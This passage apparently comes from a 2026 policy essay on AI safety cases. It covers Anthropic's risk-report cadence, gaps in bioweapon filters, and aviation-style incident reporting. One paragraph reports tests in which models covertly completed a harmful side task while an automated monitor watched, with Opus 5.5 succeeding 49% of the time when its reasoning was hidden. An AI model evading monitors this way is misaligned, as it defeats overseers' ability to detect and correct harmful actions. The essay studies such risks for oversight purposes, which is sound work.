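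The Next Web reported an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's bioweapon filters. The first indicator could have revealed it almost immediately, but only if the total number of conversations came from a separate source, such as the servers that run the model. The filter's own log would list only the conversations it had checked, so coverage calculated from that log would have stayed at 100% throughout the gap.

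Some indicators are slow to show a change. Suppose that each week a developer checks 1,000 attempts to get past a filter, and the success rate doubles from one in 1,000 to two. The weekly count of successes rises from about one to about two, which could easily be chance, so the developer would need roughly three months of data to be fairly sure the rate had risen. Checking 12,000 attempts a week would shorten this to about a week.

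Cârlan and colleagues also stress that the original argument still has to be right. Boeing could have monitored the stabiliser's movements on every test flight without learning that it had misjudged how pilots would react to a faulty sensor. Indicators are most useful for conditions a developer already knows its argument depends on, which include many of those that failed in 2025 and 2026.

### How quickly a risk report goes out of date

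Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to update its overall safety argument in a risk report every three to six months. Each report has a coverage date no more than 30 days before publication. It covers every model released by that date, and any internal model that the company has found to pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports.

Stating the date a report covers is good practice, because it tells readers which models the conclusions apply to. For example, METR was able to point out that neither the February report nor its own review of it applied to Mythos Preview. But a report starts to go out of date immediately. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) notes that the August 2026 report covers the situation on 15 July, before Anthropic released Opus 5. Opus 5 was already on sale when the report came out. More models followed,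 and Anthropic (2026) summarises several of them on its transparency page.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 July | Coverage date of the August risk report |
| Between mid-July and early August | Opus 5 |
| 14 August | Publication of the risk report |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 |
| September | Opus 5.5 |
| September | Sonnet 5.5 |
| October | Haiku 5.5 |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |

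Anthropic made at least six releases between 15 July and early December, or about one every 24 days, counting each Fable and Mythos pair as one release because they share an underlying model. At that rate, about four releases would fall between reports published three months apart, and seven or eight between reports published six months apart. The information in a report can also be a month old at publication, so just before a six-month report is replaced, it may be seven months out of date, and about nine releases could fall in that time. When the policy was new, Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, already thought three to six months was long for a company that released a model every two months.

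The count overstates the problem, because many of these models are less capable than one that Anthropic has already assessed. The policy also requires a separate analysis when the company releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. Between reports, Anthropic relies mainly on comparisons with models it has already assessed. It argued, for instance, that Sonnet 5.5 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research because Opus 5.5 was at least as capable and had not crossed it.

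Such comparisons are reasonable for a weaker model, but they cannot show that an old argument still holds for a stronger one. The August report relies heavily on the claim that models probably cannot misbehave without leaving signs. Anthropic later tested whether models could secretly carry out a harmful side task while an automated monitor watched. On one test, with their reasoning hidden from the monitor, Haiku 5.5 succeeded 6% of the time and Opus 5.5 succeeded 49%. The monitor can normally read a model's reasoning, so the Opus 5.5 result does not refute the claim, but it does show how much the claim depends on that access. In a dynamic safety case, such a result could lead the company to review the claim immediately.

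The policy also has no clear rule for what happens when Anthropic discovers that an old analysis was wrong. Its two triggers for an extra analysis concern new or riskier models. On 23 July 2026, after the August report's coverage date but three weeks before its publication, Anthropic began the review that uncovered its cybersecurity incidents, so it could raise its risk rating in that report. If it had started the review a month later, the rating of "very low" could have stood until the next report, unless the company chose to correct it sooner.

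Publishing more often would help, but it can leave less time for careful testing. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy required the company to test its models every three months. After finishing one round three days late, it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests, according to Anthropic (2026).

An easier improvement would be to state in each report which later models it covers. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) listed conditions that a future model would have to meet to be covered, and concluded that Opus 4.1 met them. Like the FDA's change control plans, these conditions set the limits on what is covered before the company has a new product to sell. Anthropic could also list the discoveries that would require it to correct a report within days.

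### Learning from incidents

In October 1974, a United Airlines crew misunderstood an instruction while approaching an airport near Washington and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Partly in response, NASA set up a confidential reporting system in 1976, which now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year from pilots, air traffic controllers and others.

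Pilots have a reason to report safety problems to NASA. Ouyang explains in *Stratospheric safety standards* that limited immunity lets them keep their licences after an unsafe act if it was unintentional. NASA removes names from the reports and cannot punish anyone. Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports does not show how common a problem is, but a single report can reveal a hazard that a safety assessment missed. The NTSB investigates accidents but leaves enforcement to the FAA, which can order every operator of an aircraft type to fix a fault.

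The 737 MAX shows how such a system can still fail. The day before the first crash, another crew had the same fault on the same aircraft and landed. Indonesia's investigators found that the crew's log entry left out the shaking control column and the procedure they used to stop the stabiliser, so neither the mechanics nor the next crew knew about them. After the crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet could have as many as 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix MCAS. The agency reminded pilots of the emergency procedure but let the planes keep flying, and the second crash followed within five months.

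AI developers have a far shorter history of sharing incidents, but one disclosure in 2026 worked much as aviation's system is meant to. OpenAI's report of an incident prompted Anthropic to search its own records, and Anthropic found three incidents it had missed.

Developers also have an advantage over airlines, because they can keep transcripts of nearly everything a model does in testing. When a new kind of failure is discovered, they can search months of old records for it. According to Rep. Casar's office, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs. But the office complains in its letter that the company had not fully explained which models and period those runs covered, or whether it could confirm that there were no other incidents. After a plane crash, the NTSB can examine the records itself. No equivalent body investigates AI incidents, so outsiders have to rely on the company's answers.

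The laws described earlier require developers to report the most serious incidents within days, but they don't cover most near misses. Ouyang describes a proposal by researchers at MIT and elsewhere to apply both of aviation's methods to AI in health care, with limited immunity for people who report unsafe tools and an independent body to investigate failures. The same approach could work for frontier models. An engineer who has left a test computer connected to the internet is more likely to report it if they won't lose their job for doing so, and other developers could then check their own computers before a model finds the connection.
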